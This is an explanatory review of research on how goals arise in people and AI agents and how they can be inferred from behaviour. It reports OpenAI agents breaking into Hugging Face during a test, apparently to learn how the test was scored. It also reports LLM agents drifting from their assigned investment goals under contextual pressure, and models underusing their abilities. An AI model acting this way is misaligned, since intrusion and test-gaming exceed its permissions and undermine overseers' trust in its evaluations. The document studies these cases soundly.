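Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, came closest to making an arbitrary outcome rewarding. They trained a small language model on a text maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. Neither emoji had good or bad associations beforehand. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the results in detail. After training, reaching one emoji produced nearly the opposite pattern of activity from reaching the other. The same patterns also distinguished right from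 wrong answers to unrelated questions. Pushing activity towards the penalty side made the model backtrack, refuse and report less confidence, even in a copy that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training had connected the emojis to an existing estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. This connection came from repeated reward, so the emojis are more like the rats' signal than like McDougle's pictures.

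A signal that can change behaviour may still play little part in producing it. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed a model's actions by steering along a direction related to value. But when they removed the direction, the model's responses to the original cues barely changed. They also concluded that the direction is not a single measure of good and bad that is independent of what came before. One possible reason is that, under the distance theory, a reward signal should depend on what came before, as the thirsty animal's does.

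Williams adds that signals like these may be beliefs that a desire has been satisfied, or may track the feelings of a character the model is playing, without being anything like pleasure or pain. A belief about success is still useful for finding goals, because success is always success at something. The signal alone does not identify the goal, but researchers can vary the outcome and see when the signal changes. If it rises when the mouse reaches an empty corner and stays flat when the mouse reaches the cheese elsewhere, the corner is a better guess at the goal than the cheese.

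McDougle's experiment could be adapted in the same way. A researcher would tell a language model which of two meaningless symbols is the goal, let it learn which answers produce that symbol, and then swap the labels. If goals work in the model as they do in people, the reward-like signal should follow the new label without further training, and respond more strongly to an unexpected success than to an expected one. The researcher could also use several goal symbols of the same colour, then show a new symbol of that colour and check whether the signal responds as it does to a success. If it did, that would reveal that the model had compressed the goals into a rule about colour. Nobody appears to have run these tests with goals that a model has only been told about.

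## How people choose goals and keep to them

In the experiments with goal pictures, the experimenter decided what counted as success. Outside the laboratory, people mostly decide for themselves, often without expecting a reward, and may stick with their choice for years. *Intrinsic motivation* is psychologists' term for the drive to do something for its own sake, for example out of curiosity or for the pleasure of getting better at it. Computer scientists have written formulas for this drive to make artificial agents explore, and psychologists have tested some of these formulas on people.

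### Four measures of what is interesting

*Novelty* measures how rarely someone has tried an activity. If they have tried it n times, out of T attempts at anything, a typical formula is

novelty = √(log T / (n + 1))

*Prediction error* here covers surprises of any kind, not only those about rewards:

prediction error = |outcome − prediction|

*Learning progress* is the rate at which they are improving:

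learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate

*Empowerment* measures how many further options something opens up. In a game where combining two objects may produce a third, the empowerment of a combination is

empowerment = P(it works) × Σ P(result) × (number of new objects the result can lead to)

where the sum runs over all the possible results. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, used this formula and the one for novelty, which they call uncertainty.

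These measures can recommend different activities. Suppose someone can guess the colour of the next card from any of three decks, and has made 150 guesses so far. One deck contains only red cards, one follows a pattern they are beginning to work out, and one is in random order. A wrong guess counts as an error of 1, and the table uses the last ten guesses on each deck for prediction error and learning progress:

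| Deck | Guesses so far | Right in the last ten | Novelty | Prediction error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All red | 100 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern | 40 | 1 of 5, then 4 of 5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Random | 10 | 2 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0 |

Someone who seeks novelty or prediction errors would choose the random deck, where there is nothing to learn, while someone who seeks learning progress would choose the pattern deck. After 90 more guesses on the random deck, its novelty falls to 0.23, below the pattern deck's 0.37, so the novelty seeker would switch. But someone who seeks prediction errors has no reason to leave, because the random deck's cards remain unpredictable.

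Learning progress has a weakness too. If the dealer changes the pattern and the guesser drops from four correct guesses out of five to one out of five, progress is −0.6. The guesser would then avoid the deck just when there is something new to learn from it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend ignoring the minus sign.

Colas and colleagues point out that curious agents do not represent goals if they are rewarded only for novelty, surprise or better predictions. Engineers can instead reward an agent for getting better at reaching goals it sets itself, which requires the agent to represent those goals.

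### Do people look for progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played a guessing game with four families of monsters. On each turn, players saw a monster, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which determined the food. The second family also varied in an irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, players made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and that a test would follow. The others only had to complete the guesses.

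Players who expected a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Players who did not expect a test spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family and 23% on the random one. Even so, 52 of these 186 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

appeal = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

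calculated from the player's last 15 guesses on that family. For more than 70% of players, this fitted their choices better than either measure alone. Among players who preferred difficult families, those guided mainly by progress mastered all three learnable ones 64% of the time, compared with 35% for those guided mainly by low success rates, who spent more time on the random monsters. But the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, on a normalised scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Progress therefore affected people's choices, but many players must have moved away from families on which they were improving.

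Other experiments found a more consistent attraction to learning progress and novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues report that people were more likely to stay with an activity while they were learning quickly, and that they chose the next one partly for its expected progress and partly for its novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 children who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding showed similar preferences.

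Success rates miss some kinds of progress. Someone who tries one combination after another on a lock fails every time until the last, yet each failure rules out a possibility. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this *latent* learning progress. They had 175 people play alchemists, who chose a potion on each of 144 turns and tried to make it by adding ingredients in the right order. Each potion had one correct sequence, out of 12 possible sequences for some potions and 24 for others. The researchers tracked how much a player still had to try:

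remaining = 1 − (sequences tried / sequences possible)

and set this to 0 once the player had found the recipe. After nine different failures on a potion with 12 possible sequences, the remaining share is 0.25, while ordinary learning progress is still 0.

A model based on this measure and the success rate best fit about 63% of players, compared with 12% for a model that used ordinary learning progress instead. Players typically preferred potions they had not yet mastered but had nearly worked out, and many stayed with one potion until they solved it. The result held after allowing for a tendency to repeat choices, which might produce the same pattern. The game suits the measure unusually well because each new failure eliminates exactly one recipe from a short list, whereas a failed draft of a novel does not rule out a known share of the possibilities.

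Brändle and colleagues tested empowerment with data from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine objects in pairs to discover up to 720 objects. The discoveries are the only reward. Combining life with clay makes a human, which can lead to 83 more objects, whereas combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. Players cannot know in advance what a new object will lead to, so the researchers approximated their intuitions with neural networks that used the meanings of the objects' names.

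Across 29,493 players and 4.7 million attempts, empowerment was a better predictor of which combinations people tried (weight 0.38) than novelty was (0.22). Next, 97 people played a smaller version of the game, and another 98 played that version with scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The preference for empowering combinations disappeared in the nonsense version. This makes sense, because people cannot seek out useful objects without knowing what each object is.

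Only a combination that works can open up new options, so players who seemed to seek empowerment may also have been choosing combinations they expected to work. When Brändle and colleagues compared each choice only with alternatives that would have had the same result, success or failure, empowerment still had an effect, but its weight was only 0.08. Much of the apparent desire for empowerment may therefore be a desire to find combinations that work.

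### Goals with no apparent use

People also set themselves goals that seem to serve no purpose, such as crossing a room without touching the floor. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (*In praise of folly*, 2024) note that many such goals seem to have little to do even with gaining information. They suggest that these goals are valuable because they give thinking a structure. Someone who wants to avoid the floor has to ask which furniture will hold their weight and how far they can jump, questions they might never have asked if they had only set out to explore the room. The ideas they come up with may be useful for other purposes.

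Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, found that four- and five-year-olds went to unnecessary trouble to fetch or search for things while playing, but acted efficiently when they had a practical purpose. The children also took it as a sign of play when someone else made needless effort. So they could find the easy way but chose not to take it when playing, much like the adults whose invented games required throwing a ball into a bin instead of dropping it in. It is harder to show that the extra effort teaches children anything, because almost any goal gives thinking some structure. A good test would have to compare what people learn from silly goals with what they learn from sensible ones.

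### Why people stick to their goals

Once people have a goal, they are reluctant to give it up. They finish races injured and stay in a slow queue while the next one moves faster. Economists often explain this as a *sunk-cost* error, in which people base their next decision partly on money, time or effort they cannot recover. According to prospect theory, losses feel larger than gains of the same size, so people carry on with a failing project hoping to avoid a loss.

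Holton, Niv and O'Reilly reply in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025) that people become attached to a goal before they have invested anything in it. In an experiment they describe, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their goal after learning the costs, though they had not yet spent anything on it.

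Holton and colleagues think stubbornness has three benefits, the first being that it saves thought. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe and restaurant for the rest of the day. In theory, a perfect planner would not need goals, because it could work out the best series of actions for its whole life. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit* (Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues, 2020), people steered a simulated farm towards a target state. Models with limited attention or foresight predicted their actions better than a model of perfect planning. People with such limits have good reason to narrow what they think about.

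Another benefit is protection from temptation. People tend to discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently, which psychologists often describe with the formula

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose the lasagne is worth 10 and will be ready at eight in the evening, a takeaway is worth 6 and available at six, and k is 1 per hour. At ten in the morning, the lasagne has a discounted value of 10/11, or 0.91, and the takeaway 6/9, or 0.67. At six, outside the takeaway shop, the lasagne's discounted value is 10/3, or 3.3, and the takeaway's is 6. Someone who compares the options again then will buy the takeaway, while someone who treats dinner as settled may walk past the shop without noticing it.

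Goals also motivate people when their real reasons for acting are too distant or abstract to guide each step. In an example that Holton and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people may play football for exercise or to see friends, but once the game starts they want to win. People can go wrong if they continue to pursue a goal after it has stopped serving their reasons for adopting it.

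In an earlier experiment by Holton and others, people worked step by step towards a chosen goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed. They still responded when their goal lost value, but increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives, even when they should have switched. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. This suggests that people monitor the current goal against some standard, such as the progress they expected, instead of constantly comparing it with the alternatives. Animals seem to decide when to leave a feeding place in a similar way.

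The evidence shows that people can be stubborn without sunk costs, but it doesn't rule out that sunk costs also make them more stubborn. People who increasingly ignore the alternatives as they advance might be filtering out distractions, protecting what they have invested, or both. Even if stubbornness helps in general, it can be a mistake in a particular case, as it was for participants who lost rewards by not switching. The argument that stubbornness is beneficial implies that people should become more stubborn when temptation is likely or information is hard to get. Evidence that they do would strengthen the argument, but Holton and colleagues list this as an open question.

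### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly argues in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020) that people value goals differently before and after they commit to them, and he uses this to explain procrastination. Pursuing a goal produces a kind of tunnel vision, in which progress is rewarding and giving up is unpleasant. Because a bad choice can trap them, people choose cautiously and prefer goals with quick, certain rewards to an overdue essay or a tax return. Once they start the essay, they find it less unpleasant than they expected.

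O'Reilly takes this surprise as clear proof that people value goals in two different ways, but a simpler explanation is that they value the essay in the same way throughout and just overestimate beforehand how unpleasant it will be. Holton and colleagues describe an experiment that supports a related distinction. People tended to choose a goal by habit, based on what had brought rewards before, but planned flexibly how to reach it. This shows that people make the two decisions differently, but not necessarily that they value different things.

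If an AI agent works in a similar way, a value that researchers read from its activity while it is choosing a goal may not predict when it will give up. They would have to measure its activity both before and after it commits to the goal.

### Agents that set their own goals

Some artificial agents are designed to choose their own goals. Colas and colleagues call them *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Such an agent generates a goal code, tries to reach the goal, scores itself with the matching progress function and learns from the result. Many of these agents choose goals based on their learning progress, so they avoid both goals they have mastered and goals they cannot learn. Molinaro and colleagues knew of none that used latent progress, which could guide an agent before its first success.

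Such agents are useful for checking methods of finding goals, because researchers can record which goal an agent is pursuing at every moment. For example, the mouse on the grid might set itself a new target square on each run. A researcher who can see only its later activity and its behaviour tries to name the square, then checks the answer against the record. A probe could do well by finding a copy of the code that the mouse received as input, so the researcher should also replace the code partway through a run and check that the method detects the change. Some agents also learn the scoring function. If that function wrongly gives full marks for the square next to the target, a good method should reveal that the mouse is aiming for the wrong square.

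*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language model agent that takes in requests and feedback but writes its own next task in words. These written tasks are a readable record of its goals, but not a fully reliable one, since a model may write down one task and do another.

### When agents drift from their goals

Most language model agents get their goals from people, and these goals do not always last. The experiments in *Technical Report*, which showed agents drifting after they had worked on an instrumental goal, took place in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or, in other runs, to maximise profits. News stories and emails then argued for the opposite goal without ever ordering the agent to change. The researchers measured drift as

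drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure

so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents that were supposed to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those that were supposed to minimise emissions between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's one and only goal.

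Even with this stronger wording, agents did worse when they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. The other agents also failed to sell old stocks more often than they failed to buy the right new ones.

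An agent that keeps pursuing profit after profit has served its purpose resembles Sidgwick's footballer, but the cause may be simpler. When the researchers replaced the agents' own messages from the profit phase with nonsense, the agents drifted further as the amount of nonsense increased. A single token repeated to the same total length had much less effect. This suggests that the agents copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, which is closer to habit than to commitment, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The result also weakens the case that the agents' goals had really changed. Their stated goals had drifted too, but a model that copies its earlier text may also copy the goals stated in it.

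These models date from 2024, and the researchers warned that their test was already too easy for the best ones. But *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) concludes that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals.

Researchers could build on Holton's experiment to test whether an agent is committed to a goal or only copying its past behaviour. They could let the agent choose between two projects and work on one for a while, then either lower the value of that project or raise the value of the other by the same amount. An agent that only copies its past behaviour should carry on in both cases. One that compares all its options should respond equally to both changes, and one that commits as people do should respond more to the drop in its current project's value. No published study seems to have tried this with a trained agent.

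### What models do when nobody sets a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six language models a memory they could write to and a way to message a human operator, and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its last response in each cycle became a note to itself for the next. This test is more open than asking models to choose between pairs of options.

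Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the model gave itself a project. For example, OpenAI's o3 invented a variation on an algorithm based on ants' scent trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code, which it could not run. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and decided to predict only the type of action next time. In the other seven, the model philosophised about its own nature. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, and all three of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4's three runs each followed a different pattern.

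This is weak evidence of lasting goals. Each model had only three runs, and Szeider used settings that make a model's output less varied, which may explain some of the consistency. The instructions described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it had a task of sorts. In Gemini's run, the operator added that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training data and design, not to self-awareness.

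### Curiosity in systems not trained to be curious

Theories of curiosity predict what an agent will do if it finds novelty, surprise, progress or new options rewarding, but they do not imply that every capable agent will. A network trained only to predict text or complete tasks has no such reward built in, so the theories make no direct prediction about it.

A model may still behave as if it were curious, either because exploring helped it complete tasks during training or because it picked up the behaviour from human writing. In the first case, it should explore less when only a few turns are left, since it will have little chance to use what it learns. In the second, it should make some of the same choices as people, including their mistakes. Szeider's runs cannot distinguish these explanations, because the models were not given activities of known difficulty to choose from.

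Ten's monster game would provide a test. Researchers could give a language model agent the game with new monsters, without telling it to learn, and fit the same formula to its choices. If the agent seeks progress, it should leave the easiest family once it has mastered it, give up on the random one, and spend most of its time on the families where it is still improving. Researchers could then vary the number of turns left to see whether the agent explores only when it could still use what it learns. An agent that passed both tests would behave like a curious person, but it might still have no goal beyond the next guess. The published work does not seem to include this test either.

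## Working out a goal from behaviour

Ten and colleagues worked out what attracted their players by fitting a formula to the players' choices. People draw similar conclusions about one another with no formula at all. Someone who sees a woman walk down the street, stop, turn round and run back may decide that she changed her mind, or that she had a letter to post and has now posted it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers do this by *inverse planning*, which means asking which goal would make the observed behaviour sensible. Their model combines Bayes' rule with a rule about how planners act:

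P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. An action's value is minus the effort needed to reach the goal if the agent starts with that action, so efficient actions are more probable. A larger β describes an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

### Cheese or apple?

Suppose the mouse starts in the middle of the bottom row of the five-by-five grid, with cheese in the top right corner and an apple in the top left. An observer thinks the mouse is equally likely to want either. If journeys are measured in steps and β is 0.69, every extra step an action adds to the journey halves that action's probability. A step away from the food adds two steps, because the mouse has to come back, and a bump into the outer wall adds one.

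| Step | Probability if it wants the cheese | Probability if it wants the apple | Probability that it wants the cheese, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Up | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

On the second step, a mouse that wants the cheese gives "up" and "right" a weight of 1 each and "left" and "down" a quarter each, so "right" has a probability of 1/2.5, or 0.4. For a mouse that wants the apple, "right" leads away from the food and has a probability of 0.1. The odds therefore move to four to one in favour of the cheese. The last step brings the mouse closer to both foods, but it is slight evidence for the cheese, because a mouse that wanted the apple might well have turned left.

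Suppose the mouse instead goes left twice after its two steps to the right. An observer who assumes it has had the same goal all along still slightly favours the cheese, with a probability of 0.58. An observer who assumes a one-in-four chance that the mouse chooses its goal afresh after each step gives the cheese a probability of only 0.25.

### How people judge

Baker and colleagues showed people animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people judged partway through a route which of three marked places the alien was heading for. In the second, another 16 saw a longer stretch of the route and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table shows how well four models' predictions correlated with people's judgements:

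| What the model assumes | Goal during the route | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The alien wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a rule of thumb that ignores everything before the latest step. In the first experiment, it did almost as well as the best model because the two usually make similar predictions. Their predictions differ when the latest steps are ambiguous and the earlier ones are not. In some mazes, there was a short cut to place B through a gap in a wall, but the alien walked round the wall. Even when its latest steps suited A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely, apparently because an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. The rule of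 thumb gave A and B about equal probability.

In the third experiment, people inferred a subgoal more readily when an alien took a long detour, and when it passed through the same spot from several starting places. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer who can add subgoals freely can explain any path, so their model gives goals with subgoals a lower prior probability.

These correlations are very high, but they measure agreement with people, who may be wrong. The participants also heard in advance that the aliens were intelligent and, in the first experiment, that each was pursuing one of the marked goals. This kind of inverse planning picks the best goal from a list, so it would assign one to a Braitenberg vehicle too. To avoid that, the list has to include explanations that involve no goal, an extension Baker and colleagues were working on.

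### Plans that go wrong

An agent's plan can fail even though its goal is clear. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied mazes with gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. An agent may use its only key on the first door it meets, then find that the gem is behind a second. A method that assumes agents always reach their goals cannot account for this failure.

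The β in Baker's rule allows for mistakes, but only as random slips in acting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the agent explores a limited number of possibilities, follows the most promising partial plan and plans again when that plan runs out. Their algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the step and extends a plan only if it has run out. The observer therefore doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every possible goal in advance.

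The difference matters when an agent turns back. In one maze, the agent's first moves suggested that it wanted the yellow gem, but then it went back for a second key that it needed for the blue one. People and the algorithm both switched their guesses to blue. A standard method, which models errors as random slips, still favoured yellow because it treated the return as a slip that the agent then corrected. Over ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed, the algorithm's guesses correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method. Only eight people took part in this pilot study, so the exact figures are uncertain.

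The researchers also knew the true goals, so they could check the algorithm's accuracy as well as its agreement with people. Three quarters of the way through a run, the algorithm ranked the right goal first in 74% of the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, and in 87% of runs of a computer-security task with 20 possible goals. The standard method did better on both (80% and 100%) when it had access to the agents' routes in advance, which is impossible in practice. Without that access, it did no better than guessing. On routes that five people had produced, the algorithm was right 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in a task where the goal was to spell a word with blocks.

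### Inferring a program

In all of these studies the candidate goals were simple, such as a place to reach or an object to pick up. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues tried to infer goals as elaborate as the games people had invented in the simulated bedroom. Their new environment resembles the video game *Angry Birds*. The player chooses the angle and power of a shot and launches a ball among bins, shelves, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. Each participant explored five levels, invented a goal for each and assigned points to different outcomes. One goal awarded 10 points for landing the ball in the top bin and 5 for getting it over the conveyor belts without hitting the portal, and deducted 5 for hitting the portal. Participants then recorded at least six attempts at their own goal.

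The researchers collected 394 goals. A language model translated each into a reward-producing program, and the researchers checked the translations and corrected any errors. They used 354 of the goals for the inference, leaving out those with fewer than six recorded attempts or hardly any attempts that scored.

The method takes a player's shots and a set of candidate goals, one of which is the player's own. For each candidate it goes through these steps:

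1. Run the program on all 36,000 possible shots (100 levels of power and 360 angles) and record the scores.
2. Put the scores on a common scale and blur them, so that a near miss gets some of the credit for a hit.
3. Turn the blurred scores into probabilities, with higher-scoring shots more likely.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the shots the player actually took.

It then picks the candidate with the highest product. Step 1 is possible only because each attempt is a single launch. In most tasks, nobody could try every possible course of action.

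Davidson and colleagues tested the method on sets of two to eight candidate goals from the same level. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two candidates and 12.5% with eight. They report accuracy "substantially above chance" for every number of candidates, and above chance on every level, but describe the method as far from perfect. Its model of individual shots was weak, though several shots together can still clearly favour one goal. On goals held back from tuning, real shots had an average log-probability of −9.6, compared with −10.5 under random shooting, which makes a real shot about 2.4 times as likely under the model.

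The weakness comes partly from assuming that players always try to score as highly as they can. Players sometimes miss, and some may have shown a range of outcomes on purpose. A player who aims at the portal to demonstrate the penalty produces evidence against the true goal. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding models of imperfect planning and of teaching. The method also only chooses from a list that already contains the answer. They leave for later the harder task of writing a program for a goal that nobody has listed.

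### Why so many rewards fit

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Suppose a mouse always takes a shortest route from the bottom left corner to cheese in the top right. Many of the rewards that fit this behaviour, such as shaped versions of one another, represent the same goal, so it hardly matters which of them the researcher picks.

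Other rewards, with different content, fit the behaviour equally well. If the cheese never moves, a reward for reaching the corner fits, and so does a reward for taking exactly this series of steps. Even a reward of 0 for everything fits, since the mouse's route is then as good as any other. More recordings of the same behaviour in the same grid would not help tell these rewards apart.

Goals are harder to infer from behaviour when the agent's abilities are also uncertain, as Baker's models show on a small scale. In the model with one fixed goal, every detour had to be an error by the agent, while in the model with subgoals, a detour could be a deliberate stop on the way to the final goal.

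Arghal and colleagues note that experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent saw its whole environment, always chose the best action and generalised perfectly, and if researchers could design new environments for it. They doubt that language model agents meet these conditions, and one of their results illustrates why. They told an agent to reach a goal square and left a key in the grid, but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps led towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it collected a key lying on one of them 67% of the time. An observer using inverse planning might conclude that the agent wanted the key, but the agent might instead have learned that keys usually help, or just have been distracted.

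People sometimes have to infer goals from behaviour after real harm has occurred. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. It based this on an investigation of the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together.

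Written reasoning can help to separate goals that call for the same actions, as long as it reflects what drives the behaviour.

### Does the agent have a goal at all?

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal an agent has. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask to what extent it makes sense to credit the agent with a goal at all. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

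Their measure starts with a possible goal, written as a utility function. For every level of success an agent could have, they find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent and compare it with a random guess:

score = average of [log P(action | best such policy) − log P(action | random choice)]

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Predicting by coin flip gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always walks away from it also scores 0.69, because avoiding cheese so reliably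 isn't due to chance either.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made an agent's actions more random, its score fell almost to zero, both for the reward they had given it and for the best utility function that a neural network could find. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. But the score for the best utility function the network could find hardly changed (34.3 and 35.4). The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour also fitted the goal of reaching only those squares. The measure correctly detected that the agent was pursuing a goal, but gave a higher score to a narrower goal than the real one.

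The measure also has difficulty distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will seem at least as directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. This helps researchers who cannot wait to observe the later outcome, but it also means that a high score can belong to a subgoal.

The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If a utility function is allowed to refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. But if the researcher leaves out the outcome the agent cares about, the score may be far too low.

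### Does the agent do its best?

A low score on MacDermott's measure may mean that an agent has no goal, or that it is bad at reaching the one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses its abilities on a task it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

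One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. The researchers tested how well it measured in a separate task, where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated towers average 16.8, and the model's actual towers average 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over random divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its poor measurements allow.

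The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest from early 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, even though no task involved more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models' scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only a little.

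Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as an unwillingness to use an ability. But combining several abilities may itself be an ability that the separate tasks do not measure. A model that loses track of a long job would score low however much it "wanted" to succeed. This explanation fits the small effect of encouragement at least as well as unwillingness does. Their other measures of persistence have a similar weakness. For example, they counted how many measurements a model took before answering, but noted that language models can get stuck repeating themselves, which looks like determination. A devaluation test would help, since a model that is only repeating itself should carry on after the result stops mattering.

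### Asking a model to choose

Researchers can also look for goals by asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models many such pairs and tried to assign each outcome a utility that would explain the choices. The choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models, which the researchers took as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

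Coherent choices rule out random answering, but a model could choose coherently without any tendency to bring about the outcomes it chooses. It could have learned from human writing which outcomes people consider better. A forced choice also gives an indifferent model no direct way to indicate that it is indifferent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports the most relevant later evidence, a gap between preferences and performance. The gap has other possible explanations, but it makes treating stated preferences as goals risky.

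### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They hold that a score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

The first example is a mouse that wants cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random and searching for cheese look the same. MacDermott's measure gives both a score of 0, which is also the highest score possible in that grid. MacDermott and colleagues allow for such cases by presenting the score as evidence and warning that a lack of evidence does not mean that a goal is absent. Putting cheese in the grid would make it possible to tell the two behaviours apart.

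Their objection about detail is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger? Any description of a goal can be made more specific by adding a condition that all the behaviour so far satisfies. An experimenter can distinguish between two descriptions by finding a situation in which they predict different behaviour, but no series of experiments will distinguish between all of them. Researchers may not need to make every distinction in practice. Someone deciding whether to trust a robot with a kitchen has to know whether it will knock over a child to reach the coffee, but can leave many finer distinctions open.

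Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these methods assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff. An observer can only interpret this by working out what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, had already extended inverse planning to several agents to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. Inverse planning can therefore handle several agents in principle, but the amount of computation remains a concern when many interact.

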